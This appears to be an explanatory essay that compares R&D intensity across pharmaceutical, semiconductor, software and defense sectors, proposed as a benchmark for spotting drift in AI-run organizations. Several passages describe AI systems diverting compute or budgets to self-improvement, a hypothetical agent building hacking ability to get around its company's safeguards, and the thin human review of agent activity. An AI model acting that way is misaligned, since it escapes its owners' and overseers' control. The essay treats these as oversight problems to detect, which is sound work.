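# Research and development intensity across industries as a baseline for AI organizations

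## What is research intensity, and why apply it to an organization run by AI?

Research and development (R&D) is systematic work to gain new knowledge or to turn knowledge into new or better products and processes. Research intensity is what an organization spends on that work divided by its revenue in the same period, as a percentage. Revenue is what customers pay the organization for goods and services, before it subtracts costs. A company that sells $50 million of machine tools a year and spends $2 million designing better ones has a research intensity of 4%. Because research intensity is a ratio, analysts can use it to compare companies of very different sizes.

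Official US figures come from an annual business survey that the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), part of the National Science Foundation, runs with the Census Bureau. "Research" has a broader meaning in these figures than in ordinary speech. According to NCSES's *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion*, only 6% of the $722 billion in 2023 went to basic research, which has no immediate application in view. Another 15% went to applied research and 79% to development, which includes improving existing products.

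Accounting rules also affect measured research intensity, especially for an organization whose main research tool is computers. NCSES leaves the purchase price of long-lived equipment out of R&D and counts only its depreciation, the loss in value that accountants charge each year. A company that buys $100 million of AI chips for its laboratory and depreciates them evenly over five years adds $20 million a year to its reported R&D, however heavily it uses the chips in the first year. In 2023, US companies spent $38 billion on buildings, equipment and other assets for domestic research, while their R&D totals included $26.6 billion of depreciation.

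### Research intensity and self-improvement share

An AI-run organization is a firm, agency or military body in which AI systems make most operating and budget decisions while people keep formal authority. The board still meets and the minister still signs, but AI systems prepare what they sign and settle most of what never reaches them. (An agency or a military body has no sales, so its budget would have to stand in for revenue.)

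No leading AI company fits that definition yet, but they are getting closer. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the evaluation group Apollo Research, describes how these companies are handing their own research over to AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. It divides the handoff into doing the work, reviewing it, and deciding what to work on. Deciding is the least advanced, because people still set the broad direction and approve the largest steps, such as releasing a model. But Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, and the companies expect to complete the handoff in 2027 or 2028.

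The same report warns that an AI agent with authority over research could spend compute, the computing capacity that trains models and runs experiments, on work that does not serve the company. Pistillo and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an agent that builds up its own hacking ability to get around the company's safeguards.

Such conduct would be drift, in which an organization gradually departs from what the people entitled to direct it want. An organization's spending on its own AI does not by itself show drift, since the owners may want exactly that. TheSELF-improvement share is the measure to watch. It is the part of an organization's spending or compute that goes to improving its own AI systems. This work overlaps heavily with ordinary product research at a company that sells AI, but the two can differ greatly at other companies.

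Take a drug firm with revenue of $1 billion. It spends $200 million on research, of which $170 million goes to finding and testing drugs and $30 million to improving the AI that runs the firm. Its research intensity is 20%, not far above the 17.8% that NCSES reports for US drug makers as a group. Its self-improvement share is 3% of revenue. Now let the budget change in two different ways:

| Case | Drug research | Work on its own AI | Research intensity | Self-improvement share (of revenue) |
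|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $170 million | $30 million | 20% | 3% |
| The firm moves $60 million from drugs to its own AI | $110 million | $90 million | 20% | 9% |
| The firm adds a $50 million drug trial | $220 million | $30 million | 25% | 3% |

Research intensity does not change when the firm triples its spending on improving its own AI, but it rises by five percentage points when the firm runs an extra drug trial, which is what its owners set it up to do. Published statistics report only research intensity. NCSES breaks the total down by industry, source of funds, company size and state, but does not separate out work on a company's own AI. A benchmark based on these figures, meaning the ratio one would expect if nothing were wrong, is therefore only indirect evidence about the self-improvement share.

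### Why an organization run by AI might spend on itself

The argument that capable AI systems would put resources into themselves goes back to *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007; published in conference proceedings in 2008). Omohundro uses "drives" to mean tendencies that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have unless something explicitly counteracts them. They include self-improvement and acquiring resources.

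The argument applies to a system with almost any goal. Omohundro's usual example is a robot whose goal is to win chess games. If the robot makes its algorithms more efficient, or learns faster, it plays better in every later game. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, describes this as better performance "forever". The robot makes each improvement once and benefits from it for as long as it runs, so an early improvement is worth more than a late one. Extra computers and money also help it win at chess. The AI managers of a drug firm, whose goal is to discover drugs, have the same reasons to spend on better AI, and to do so early.

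Omohundro's argument concerns resources in general. It contains no claim about budgets or revenue, and it does not imply that spending on oneself grows without limit. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, sets out a "resource balance principle" that points the other way: a rational system gives each of its parts resources until the last unit contributes equally everywhere. In symbols, let the organization split a fixed budget between its own AI (s) and its purpose (p), and let U be the expected value of the outcome by the system's own goals. The best split, so long as both parts get something, is the one where

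∂U/∂s = ∂U/∂p.

If another million dollars spent on AI would eventually yield more medicine than another million spent on trials, the organization should move money from trials to AI. It should stop if the gains from better AI shrink, as spending grows, to the point where another million would yield just as much medicine if spent on trials.

This is a problem for any test based on the amount alone, because a firm whose AI served its owners perfectly would also spend on that AI, perhaps heavily in the early years, when there is the most time to benefit from improvements. U stands for the system's goals, whatever they are. If those goals have drifted from the owners', the same rule gives a different split, but an outsider who sees only the split cannot tell which goals produced it. The argument is also a deduction about rational agents, not a finding from real organizations, and an AI system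 that is far from fully rational may not behave this way.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) attributes the pressure to competition between firms. In the main story, software that can manage a company spreads through nearly every industry because firms without it fall behind. The most automated firms begin to trade mainly with one another, in materials, construction, utilities and precision manufacturing, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Each firm's objective is roughly to maximize production, but the actual objective is encoded in a large, opaque set of trained parameters. Goods are cheap and plentiful, but board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them.

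Critch describes spending on AI most directly in a faster version of the story, in which automated organizations broker deals for a digital currency. Within a week, most of them find that better bargaining algorithms would earn them more, so they acquire computing resources to experiment with new methods. Many then start their own AI research programs. The stories are meant to illustrate a mechanism, and Critch neither gives a figure for this spending nor says that it takes a growing share of the organizations' income.

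In one version closely relevant to a spending test, governments that cannot follow what the automated firms are doing demand regular reports on the firms' spending patterns and how the spending relates to business objectives. Some countries then adopt looser rules to attract the firms, and their economies boom. The stricter countries relax their rules or lose significance. The reporting fails because governments compete with one another, so a better ratio would not have helped.

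A serious objection to Critch's picture is that a firm whose AI was faithful to its shareholders could automate just as fully, join the same web and reinvest just as much, and still hand over the proceeds when the shareholders asked. On this view, heavy reinvestment is ordinary business, and the harm comes from AI systems that were unfaithful to begin with. A defender of Critch can answer that boards would give up their checks on the AI one at a time to keep pace with rivals, so faithfulness would erode without anyone choosing to end it. The disagreement depends on how much those checks would slow a firm down, which nobody has measured. Both sides expect automated firms to invest heavily, so heavy investment alone doesn't show which side is right about a given firm.

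*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the argument from firms to whole societies. It argues that an economy serves people largely because it depends on them, and that this dependence weakens as AI replaces workers and takes over decisions about investment, hiring and suppliers. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and pay for labor has stayed near 60% for over a century. In the milder of the paper's two economic scenarios, people stay wealthy but lose influence, and almost all economic activity might eventually go to AI operations such as vast computing infrastructure.

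That is a stronger claim about spending than anything in Omohundro or Critch. It concerns what might happen and gives no rate. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, objects that such accounts assume uninterrupted technical progress. Kulveit and colleagues add that the drift can happen without any AI scheming, while each system follows its local instructions. If so, every firm could pass an inspection of its books while the economy as a whole moved away from what people want.

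Critch and Kulveit both describe fast growth, which can lower research intensity. Suppose the drug firm's revenue doubles to $2 billion while its spending on drug research rises to $200 million and on its own AI to $100 million. Spending on self-improvement has risen from 3% of revenue to 5%, but research intensity has fallen from 20% to 15%. Anyone who looked only at research intensity would think the firm was giving research less priority.

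### Existing proposals

Research intensity is a coarse measure, but it is useful because outsiders can see little else. AI companies choose whether to disclose how far they have automated their research, and each uses its own metrics. Even inside the companies, people read very little of what the agents do. Pistillo and colleagues report that automatic monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week and that staff review about 50 of them, which is at most 0.0001% of all agent activity. Research intensity is a ratio of two accounting totals, so it can be calculated without reading any of these records.

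Nobody seems to have proposed testing an AI organization against an industry's research ratio, although a brief search of preprints is only weak evidence of that. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes the most similar metrics. One is the distribution of a company's compute across uses, which is much closer to the self-improvement share than research intensity is. Another is the capital share of spending on AI research, which is roughly the share that goes to machines rather than people. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect both in confidence, perhaps publishing only industry totals, and that outside groups start estimating the distribution of compute from public sources. They intend the metrics to track automation and its effects on oversight, and they warn that none is reliable alone.

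*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) criticizes the proposal by Chan and colleagues for setting no sharp cutoff for excessive automation. Anthropic has published metrics on its own automated research but, according to the same paper, has not proposed thresholds at which they would trigger limits.

Kulveit and colleagues face the same difficulty. They suggest tracking the scale of unsupervised AI spending and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, but concede that many of the systems they would like to measure have no external reference points. Business research statistics at least offer a long record from outside the AI industry, because the National Science Foundation has cosponsored an annual survey since 1953.

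## How much of their revenue do pharmaceutical, semiconductor and software companies spend on research?

Semiconductor companies spend a larger share of their revenue on research than pharmaceutical or software companies do. According to NCSES, US makers of semiconductors and other electronic components did research worth 25.8% of their sales in 2023. The figure was 17.8% for drug makers and 14.6% for software publishers. The average for all US companies that do research was 5.1%.

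These percentages depend on which sales and laboratories statisticians count, so the same company can have a research intensity of 15%, 20% or 30%. Of the two main public sources, NCSES asks companies about the research they carry out in the United States, while the European Commission compiles its Scoreboard from the worldwide accounts of the largest spenders.

### The US business survey

The survey's target population is about 1.16 million for-profit companies with at least ten US employees, according to the NCSES methodology notes. It excludes farming and a few other sectors. NCSES and the Census Bureau sampled 46,000 companies for 2023. About 21,000 had reported research before. The other 25,000 had no known record of it, and the agencies include such companies to find those new to research. Companies with very large research budgets or payrolls are always in the sample, and a smaller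 company's chance of selection rises with its research spending or, if that is unknown, its payroll.

Answering the survey is mandatory, but the response rate was 71%. NCSES estimates missing answers and gives more weight to the companies that replied to make up for those that did not. The sampling error for total US business research is still small, at about 0.27%, or $2 billion out of $722 billion.

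What companies count as research is a bigger source of uncertainty. While answering the 2023 survey, some companies stopped counting spending that did not meet the official definition. Such a change can lower a company's reported research intensity even if its actual spending stays the same. NCSES says the 2023 total was meaningfully lower than it would have been under the old practice, and it will not revise the earlier years. NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026) repeats the warning that figures for 2023 and 2024 are not comparable with earlier ones.

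NCSES calculates an industry's ratio by dividing the cost of all research that its companies carry out in the United States, whoever pays for it, by those companies' total sales. The largest firms dominate the resulting weighted average. NCSES excludes companies that neither do nor fund research, so 5.1% is the average for research-active companies, and the figure for American business as a whole would be lower.

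NCSES also uses "R&D intensity" to mean a country's research spending divided by its gross domestic product (GDP). US businesses funded research equal to an estimated 2.54% of GDP in 2024. That figure is not comparable with the 5.1% because GDP leaves out what companies buy from one another to make their products, while sales figures count a chip once when its maker sells it and again in the price of the computer that contains it.

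NCSES scheduled the release of its 2024 results for October 29, 2026. SSTI's *Useful Stats*, from a US nonprofit that follows regional innovation policy, gives the 2024 total as $765 billion, 6.9% above 2023. The increase would be 6.0% over the $722 billion that NCSES first published for 2023, so either NCSES has since lowered the 2023 total or one of SSTI's numbers is slightly off. SSTI gives no ratios by industry, and growth in the total isn't enough to estimate them because an industry's ratio also depends on how fast its sales grew. Anyone applying the 2023 ratios to a real company should check them against the 2024 tables.

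### The EU Scoreboard

The European Commission's *2025 Industrial Research & Development Investment Scoreboard* covers the 2,000 companies in the world that spend the most on research, using their annual accounts for the 2024 financial year. Together they invested €1,446 billion, 6.3% more than the year before, and they account for over 90% of business-funded research worldwide.

The Commission publishes its database, so a reader can look up a particular company and compare it with its competitors. By contrast, NCSES must by law keep each company's answers confidential, and it withholds some industry totals because publishing them would reveal those answers.

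The Commission's summary gives each sector's share of all the research that the 2,000 companies do, rather than its research intensity. The table shows both beside the US figures. The US shares are calculated from NCSES's *Domestic R&D paid for and performed by the company*, which covers research that companies pay for themselves.

| Industry | Year | Source | Coverage | Research intensity | Share of all research covered |
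|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors and other electronic components | 2023 | NCSES | Research in the US | 25.8% | 7% |
| Pharmaceuticals and medicines | 2023 | NCSES | Research in the US | 17.8% | 18% |
| Software publishers | 2023 | NCSES | Research in the US | 14.6% | 8% |
| Computer systems design | 2023 | NCSES | Research in the US | 11.8% | 3% |
| All research-active companies | 2023 | NCSES | Research in the US | 5.1% | 100% |
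| Computer and communications hardware | 2024 | European Commission | 2,000 largest spenders, worldwide | Not in summary | 22.0% |
| Health | 2024 | European Commission | 2,000 largest spenders, worldwide | Not in summary | 19.9% |
| Software | 2024 | European Commission | 2,000 largest spenders, worldwide | Not in summary | 24.9% |

A sector's share of total research spending is a poor guide to its research intensity. American drug makers spend more than twice as much on research as American chip makers, but the chip makers spend a larger share of their revenue on it because their sales are so much smaller. Car makers account for 13.6% of the research spending in the Scoreboard, partly because the car industry is so large.

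The Scoreboard's five largest spenders, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple, account for about 15% of its total, according to Science|Business, a news service on research policy. Any average for the software sector largely reflects a few such companies. Their budgets are also changing quickly. *Digital firms drive surge in business R&D* (Gibson, 2026) reports that, according to the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, the largest corporate spenders raised their research budgets again in 2025.

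### Why the sources disagree about the same industry

Geography probably causes the most trouble. NCSES counts only research done in the United States, but it tells companies to include revenue from their foreign operations and subsidiaries in "domestic" sales, and leaves each company to work out the amount. A chip maker might earn $10 billion from its American operations and $10 billion from subsidiaries abroad, while spending $3 billion on research in the United States and $1 billion elsewhere.

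- If the company follows the guidance, it divides $3 billion by $20 billion and gets 15%.
- If it takes "domestic" literally and leaves out the foreign revenue, it divides $3 billion by $10 billion and gets 30%.
- Its annual accounts, which cover the whole group, show $4 billion out of $20 billion, or 20%.

The arithmetic is correct in each case, but the first figure understates the share of its income that the company spends on research, and the second overstates it. The error should be largest in industries whose companies do their research at home and sell abroad. For judging one organization, the worldwide ratio from the accounts is the better choice, since its numerator and denominator at least cover the same operations.

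Foreign ownership is a further complication. NCSES instructs the American subsidiary of a Swiss drug maker, for example, to report only on its own operations and to treat its Swiss owner as an unrelated customer. If the parent pays for a laboratory in New Jersey, the survey records the money as research funded by a foreign company, while the parent's consolidated accounts include it in the group's research budget. In 2023, foreign companies, mostly parents of US subsidiaries, paid for $26 billion of American business research, including $9 billion in pharmaceuticals.

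The official US ratio is therefore higher than the share of sales that companies spend on research from their own money. For all industries together, company-funded research was $635 billion on sales of $14 trillion, or about 4.5%, compared with the official 5.1%. Drug makers funded $114 billion themselves and received another $9 billion from foreign companies, so their official ratio of 17.8% includes at least $123 billion of research. That puts their company-funded ratio at no more than about 16.5%. The gap is much wider in defense, where the government both buys the products and funds the research.

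Contracting out, however, lowers the US ratio. The survey credits research to the company that carries it out, and drug makers hire specialist firms to run many of their trials. Suppose a drug maker with $10 billion in revenue spends $1.5 billion in its own laboratories and pays a contractor $500 million for trials. Its accounts would normally show research spending of $2 billion, or 20% of revenue. In the survey its ratio is 15%, and the other $500 million is counted in the contractor's industry, which NCSES calls scientific research and development services. That industry did $19 billion of research for other US companies in 2023, two thirds of all the research that US companies paid one another to do. NCSES does not break out how much of the $19 billion came from drug makers, so nobody can correct the 17.8% precisely, but contracting out is still a reason to expect drug companies' accounts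 to show higher ratios than the survey does.

The sources also have to assign each company to an industry. NCSES puts a whole company, with all its sales, into the line of business in which it does the most research in the United States. Suppose a firm sells $80 billion of phones and $20 billion of chips, and spends $3 billion on phone research and $4 billion on chip research. Under this rule it is a semiconductor company with a research intensity of 7%, though the intensity of its chip business alone is 20%. If it spent slightly more on phone research than on chip research, none of its research would count in the semiconductor figures. The Commission faces the same difficulty, since a company's accounts often give one research total for the entire group.

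If a company has not reported its research by line of business, NCSES uses its payroll to assign it to an industry. It picks the broad sector where the company's payroll is highest, then the industry with the highest payroll within that sector, and so on through narrower industries. A company that pays 40% of its wages in retail, 35% in drug manufacturing and 25% in food manufacturing would count as a drug manufacturer, because manufacturing makes up 60% of its payroll.

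The classification rule also matters for AI-run organizations. If an AI-run drug company began spending more on its own AI than on drugs, and reported the AI work as a separate line of business, NCSES could move it out of pharmaceuticals. A comparison with its new industry might then show nothing unusual. The benchmark for such an organization should come from the industry its owners meant it to be in, however NCSES classifies it.

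Industry labels cause a related problem, especially for software. The 14.6% is for software publishers, which funded $51.5 billion of their own US research in 2023. NCSES separately counts data processing and hosting companies, which funded slightly more, $52.8 billion. It puts search engines and other web businesses in another category, whose total it withholds. Software publishers did only about a quarter of the information sector's company-funded research, so the 14.6% covers only part of what most people would call the software industry. The Scoreboard's software category is broader. Its health category also includes more than drug makers, and its hardware category combines chips with other equipment.

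The choice of which firms to count has only a small effect on the all-industry average. American companies with 10 to 249 employees have a research intensity of 11%, more than double the figure for larger firms, but they account for only 4% of sales. Leaving them out would lower the average from 5.1% to just under 5%. The effect could be larger in drug development, where a start-up that spends $50 million on research and has no sales yet adds to the industry's research total but not to its sales. The US survey includes such a firm if it has at least ten employees, while the Scoreboard includes it only if it is among the world's 2,000 largest research spenders.

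### What the money buys

NCSES divides company-funded research into basic research, applied research and development. The differences in this split between the three industries are informative, although the categories do not itemize what companies spend the money on.

| Industry, US, 2023 | Company-funded research | Basic | Applied | Development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmaceuticals and medicines | $114.2 billion | 13% | 25% | 62% |
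| Semiconductors and other electronic components | $46.7 billion | 3% | 7% | 90% |
| Software publishers | $51.5 billion | 3% | 5% | 92% |
| All industries | $635.5 billion | 6% | 14% | 80% |

Drug companies do far more early-stage science than the others. They pay for 18% of all company-funded research in the United States but 40% of the basic research within it. In some of this basic research, scientists look for the biological causes of a disease without having a particular drug in mind. The applied research that follows includes searching for a compound that acts on one of those causes.

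Clinical trials, which test a candidate drug on people, count mostly as development, because by then the company has a specific product and is trying to get it approved. Trials usually start with a small group to see whether the drug is safe, then move on to patients to find a dose that works. The last and largest trials compare the drug with an existing treatment or a placebo. The company pays for doctors, hospitals, monitoring and data analysis at every stage, even for drugs that fail. The $71 billion that US drug makers spent on development includes the cost of trials and of other work, such as finding a reliable way to manufacture a drug.

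Improved processes also count as development, so a drug maker that builds better AI to run its business may be able to report some of the cost as development. In the example of the drug firm that moved $60 million from drug research to its own AI, much of the money could have been reported as development both before and after the move. Splitting spending into basic research, applied research and development therefore does not help an outsider find the share spent on self-improvement.

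In semiconductors, nine tenths of research and development spending goes to development, which is mainly of two kinds. Chip design means deciding what a chip should do, working out circuits with billions of components, simulating them, and paying for prototypes. Most of its cost is engineers, specialized software and computing time. Process development means finding a way to manufacture smaller or better components with few defects, which requires running silicon wafers through very expensive machines repeatedly. NCSES reports one figure for both kinds, but some companies only design chips and leave manufacturing to others, so two chip companies with the same research intensity may be spending on quite different work.

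That figure also leaves out some of the spending that advances chip technology. NCSES counts the makers of chip-manufacturing machines under machinery, where they spent $4.6 billion of their own money on development in 2023. The figure excludes work done abroad, including the process development that the manufacturer TSMC does in Taiwan for chips that American companies design and sell. The split between types of research is also uncertain, because more than half of the estimate for basic research in semiconductors rests on NCSES's adjustments for companies that did not answer.

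Software publishers spend an even larger share of their research budgets on development, mostly on engineers' time. Precise figures for pay are hard to find. In the smallest US companies, which have too few employees for the main survey, salaries and benefits made up 55% of domestic research costs across all industries in 2022, according to ITIF (2024), a Washington think tank. Software firms may well spend a larger share on people, since they have no trials or wafers to pay for. Across all companies in the main survey, research cost about $360,000 per full-time research worker in 2023, including materials, equipment and overheads.

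Research is also hard to separate from ordinary business in software. A programmer may spend the morning on a new feature, which could count as development, and the afternoon fixing a fault for a customer, which would normally be maintenance. Two firms with identical staff could report different ratios of research spending to revenue if one counted more of its programmers' time as development. Drug trials are easier to identify in a company's books because they have their own protocols and budgets.

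The ratios also show only part of what companies spend on buildings and equipment in a given year, because depreciation spreads that cost over several years. In 2023, drug makers spent $8.2 billion on long-lived assets for US research, and the information sector, which includes software, spent $7.8 billion. A software company that rents AI chips for its research would normally report the full cost in the year it uses them, so its research intensity would at first look higher than that of a competitor that bought the same chips. The difference is minor while people at desks do most of the research, but it grows as AI agents take over the work and compute replaces salaries.

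## What is the comparable ratio in defense, where the customer pays for much of the research?

Defense has at least three very different research ratios. Lockheed Martin and RTX, two large American contractors, spend about 3% of their sales on research they fund themselves. Including research that customers pay for raises RTX's figure to almost 9%. Research makes up around 17% of the US defense budget.

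| Ratio | Organization and year | Research | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company-funded ratio | Lockheed Martin, 2025 | $2.0 billion | Sales of $75.0 billion | 2.7% |
| Company-funded ratio | RTX, 2025 | $2.8 billion | Sales of $88.6 billion | 3.2% |
| Combined ratio (company and customers) | RTX, 2025 | $7.7 billion | Sales of $88.6 billion | 8.7% |
| Budget share | US Department of Defense, request for fiscal 2025 | About $143 billion | Budget of about $850 billion | 17% |

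### Company-funded and customer-funded research

Lockheed Martin makes the F-35 fighter, missiles, helicopters and satellites, mainly for the US government and its allies. According to its *Form 10-K*, the yearly filing that US law requires of listed companies, it spent $2.0 billion of its own funds on research in 2025, up from $1.6 billion in 2024. Based on the sales figures in its *2025 Annual Report*, that was 2.7% of sales in 2025 and about 2.3% in 2024.

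RTX makes Patriot air defense systems and jet engines. Its research expense was $2,807 million in 2025, according to edgar.tools, a site that compiles company filings. That is 3.2% of sales, but about half of those sales are commercial, so the figure is not purely a defense ratio. Both contractors spend a smaller share of sales on research than research-active US companies as a whole, which spend 4.5% from their own money, although fighters and missile defenses are among the most complicated products anyone makes.

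The ratios are low because customers pay for so much of the research. RTX's *2025 Annual Report* puts company- and customer-funded research together at $7.7 billion. The company paid $2.8 billion of that, and customers, some of whom may be commercial, paid the other $4.9 billion, or 64%. In the same report, RTX's chief executive tells shareholders that the company "invested over $10 billion" in research and capital expenditures, but almost half of that was customers' money.

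Customer-funded research lowers a contractor's company-funded ratio, because the customer's payment counts as sales, but raises its combined ratio. For example, a contractor that sells $10 billion of weapons and spends $300 million of its own money on research has a ratio of 3% on both measures. If the government then hires it to develop a radar for $1 billion, charged at cost, its sales rise to $11 billion. The company-funded ratio falls to 2.7%, while the combined ratio rises to 11.8% ($1.3 billion out of $11 billion). A firm that did only contract research would have a combined ratio close to 100%.

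Any comparison between a defense firm and another industry therefore depends on which ratio the source uses. The US business survey's official figure is a combined ratio, while the EU Scoreboard's should be closer to the company-funded one. The choice matters most in aerospace, where companies received $19 billion of the $32 billion that the federal government paid businesses for research in 2023, according to NCSES.

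### The research share of the defense budget

The US defense budget lists research, development, test and evaluation separately from military pay, operation and maintenance, and procurement, which is the purchase of finished equipment. For fiscal 2025, the Defense Department requested about $143 billion for this research category, out of a total of roughly $850 billion.

The budget has grown since then. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $1,072.7 billion for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. If research kept a 17% share, it would receive about $180 billion. The actual share could be higher or lower because the committee wants more money for both munitions production, which is largely procurement, and next-generation weapons, which need a lot of development.

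The share also depends on what counts as the defense budget. Nuclear weapons programs, military construction and family housing are funded in other bills, and including them would raise total spending and possibly research spending.

"Research" also means something different in the budget than in company statistics. Companies reported $32 billion of research funded by all federal agencies for 2023, less than a quarter of what the Defense Department alone requested two years later. Part of the gap is money for military laboratories, universities and test ranges. Another part is probably late engineering work on weapons that are nearly ready or already in service, which the Pentagon funds as research and a company may record as ordinary contract work. The budget share probably has the loosest definition of research of the three defense ratios.

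### How contractors recover the cost of their own research

"Company-funded" is slightly misleading in defense, because the government reimburses much of this research too. Contractors call it independent research and development, which means that the company chooses the projects and no contract requires them. Lockheed Martin says in its filing that it spreads the cost across its customer contracts as part of general overhead, along with expenses such as head-office administration. It charges customer-funded research directly to the contract it was done under.

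How much of its research spending a contractor recovers depends on the type of contract. Under a cost-reimbursable contract, the government pays the contractor's actual allowable costs, including a portion of overhead. Under a fixed-price contract, the two sides agree on a price in advance, and the contractor recovers its research costs only if that price is high enough to cover them.

Suppose a contractor spends $10 billion a year carrying out its contracts and another $300 million on independent research. Spread evenly, the research adds 3% to the cost of every contract. If $4 billion of the work is cost-reimbursable, the government pays back $120 million of the research through those contracts. The remaining $180 million falls on fixed-price work. The company may have to absorb some of that this year, but it will include expected research overhead in its cost estimates when it negotiates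 its next prices, so it can recover much of the rest through later contracts.

Defense procurement rules protect this arrangement by forbidding military departments and agencies to add their own limits on which independent research costs the government will accept, according to the text reproduced by omb.report. In return, a major contractor must report the projects behind the costs to the Defense Technical Information Center, a Pentagon office, or the costs are not allowable. A Department of Defense (2023) rule also requires the department's contract auditors to report to Congress every year on what contractors spend on independent research and on preparing bids.

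For an AI-run contractor, these project reports would be more useful than any of the ratios. The AI would have a great deal of room to choose its own subjects in independent research, but relatively little in customer-funded research, which follows a contract signed by someone outside the company. The firm could put work on its own AI into the overhead pool, and its government customers would pay for part of it unless an auditor objected. At a company of Lockheed Martin's size, an extra $200 million a year would raise the company-funded ratio by less than 0.3 percentage points. A list of projects would at least give an auditor something to question, if the descriptions were honest.

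### Research or payments to shareholders

Contractors also decide how much cash to spend on research and factories and how much to pay out to shareholders. The Defense Department studied this in its Defense Contract Finance Study, released in April 2023, which was its first comprehensive look at contract financing in over 35 years. According to the department's *DoD Releases Defense Contract Finance Study*, the work covered 20 years, and three universities and a federally funded research center carried out the main analyses.

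The study found that contractors' profit margins and cash generation were better in 2010–2019 than in 2000–2009, but a smaller share of spending went to independent research and capital expenditures. Cash paid to shareholders through dividends and stock buybacks rose by 73%. The watchdog group Project On Government Oversight quotes these findings in *Defense Industry Crying Wolf on Its Finances* to argue that the industry could afford to invest more.

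Government payment terms had helped produce the cash. According to HSToday, a homeland security news site, the study found that the industry was financially healthy in aggregate and benefited from contract financing, which is money the department pays before delivery. *Contract Financing*, a report by GAO, which audits the government for Congress, puts that financing at more than $100 billion over fiscal 2022 and 2023.

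Industry groups disagreed. One called the health of the defense industry "fair to poor", but the study described such comments as hard to reconcile with the financial data, according to Army Technology's *US Pentagon must create a level playing field for subcontractors*. The Aerospace Industries Association's *AIA Statement on New Department of Defense Contract Finance Study* (2023) was more welcoming, but stressed that cash flow drives investment in talent and innovation. On that argument, cutting contractors' cash flow would reduce research.

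The study's comparison doesn't show whether payouts displaced research. Research spending can rise in dollars while its share falls, and companies with few promising projects may reasonably return money to their owners. Reimbursement also weakens the trade-off between research and payouts. If the contractor in the example above cut $100 million of independent research, it would free only $60 million for shareholders, because it would lose $40 million of reimbursement on its cost-reimbursable work. If no customer reimbursed the research, the same cut would free the full $100 million, before tax.

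Lockheed Martin divided its cash similarly in 2025. It spent $2.0 billion on independent research and $1.6 billion on capital expenditures. It also paid $3.1 billion in dividends and bought back $3.0 billion of stock, for a total of $6.1 billion, about three times its spending on independent research (Lockheed Martin, 2026).

### Pressure to invest in 2026

The US government began to press contractors directly in 2026. The White House's *Prioritizing the Warfighter in Defense Contracting* (2026), an executive order of January 7, tells the defense secretary to identify contractors that paid dividends or bought back stock while performing poorly, producing too slowly or investing too little of their own capital in production capacity. An identified company may get 15 days to submit a board-approved remediation plan. If the plan falls short, the secretary can use contract enforcement and the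 Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industrial output.

The order also directs that future contracts prohibit buybacks and dividends during periods of poor performance or insufficient investment, and link executives' bonuses to on-time delivery and higher output instead of short-term measures such as earnings per share.

Congress took up the idea in its annual defense policy bill. Jamison (2026) reports in *Senate Panel Advances NDAA Measure Restricting Defense Contractor Stock Buybacks* that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a requirement that contractors file plans to expand production capacity. Those that fall short could face limits on shareholder payouts. The committee also backed a ban on contracts for companies that make such payouts without a waiver from the defense secretary. The Aerospace Industries Association objected that this would discourage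 investment and keep new firms out of the market, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce called it an intrusion into free markets. The bill was still pending on October 6, when the Chamber published its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

The executive order sets no minimum for research. It lets the secretary judge what counts as insufficient investment, and it is mostly concerned with investment in factories. A contractor could therefore comply fully while its research intensity fell. If Lockheed Martin kept its research at $2.0 billion while new production lines raised its sales by a fifth, to $90 billion, its company-funded ratio would drop from 2.7% to 2.2%. Ratios for defense firms will probably fall somewhat in this way after 2026, which would not by itself mean that the firms are neglecting research.

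### Organizations that have only a budget

A military command or a government agency must divide its research spending by its budget instead of its revenue. This changes what the ratio means, because people outside the organization set the budget and, in the United States, also decide how much of it goes to research.

The 2027 defense bill shows how much a budget request can change in Congress. The Senate committee's total differs from the President's request by only $25 million, or 0.002%. Within that total, the committee recommended about $92 billion more than the discretionary request for munitions, drones, shipbuilding and other priorities, so a similar amount presumably has to come from elsewhere in the bill. *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 defense budget* (McDougall, 2026) likewise describes lawmakers who support the administration's spending ambitions in some areas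 but resist its plans for using the money. In fiscal 2025, Congress passed no regular defense budget, so for the first time the military spent the whole year under a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that broadly extends earlier funding.

An AI-run command would be in the same position. Suppose it spends $1.5 billion of a $10 billion budget on research, or 15%. If the legislature grants another $5 billion for ammunition, the share falls to 10%. If the legislature instead cuts $2.5 billion from operations, the share rises to 20%. The command does the same research in all three cases, and it chose neither change.

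Revenue also carries information that a budget lacks. Customers who are free to leave will eventually buy less from a firm that neglects them in order to improve its own AI. Its revenue then falls, and its research intensity rises even if research spending stays flat, which gives outsiders a late but useful warning. An agency that neglects its purpose can keep its full budget for years, especially if the legislature relies on the agency's own reports to judge its work. Its research share would then show nothing. (Defense contractors are somewhere in between, since they have revenue but often only one major customer.)

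A budget share can still show how an organization and its funders divide money between present operations and future capability. It is most informative when split into three figures: the share the organization requests, the share the legislature grants, and the share the organization spends. The requested and spent shares reflect the organization's own choices, at least in part, while the granted share reflects the legislature's. If an AI-run command requested 15% of its budget for research one year and 25% the next, or moved money into research after the legislature had voted it for fuel, its overseers could ask about a specific decision. They would need to know who wrote the request, though, because a ministry or president may revise it before the legislature sees it.

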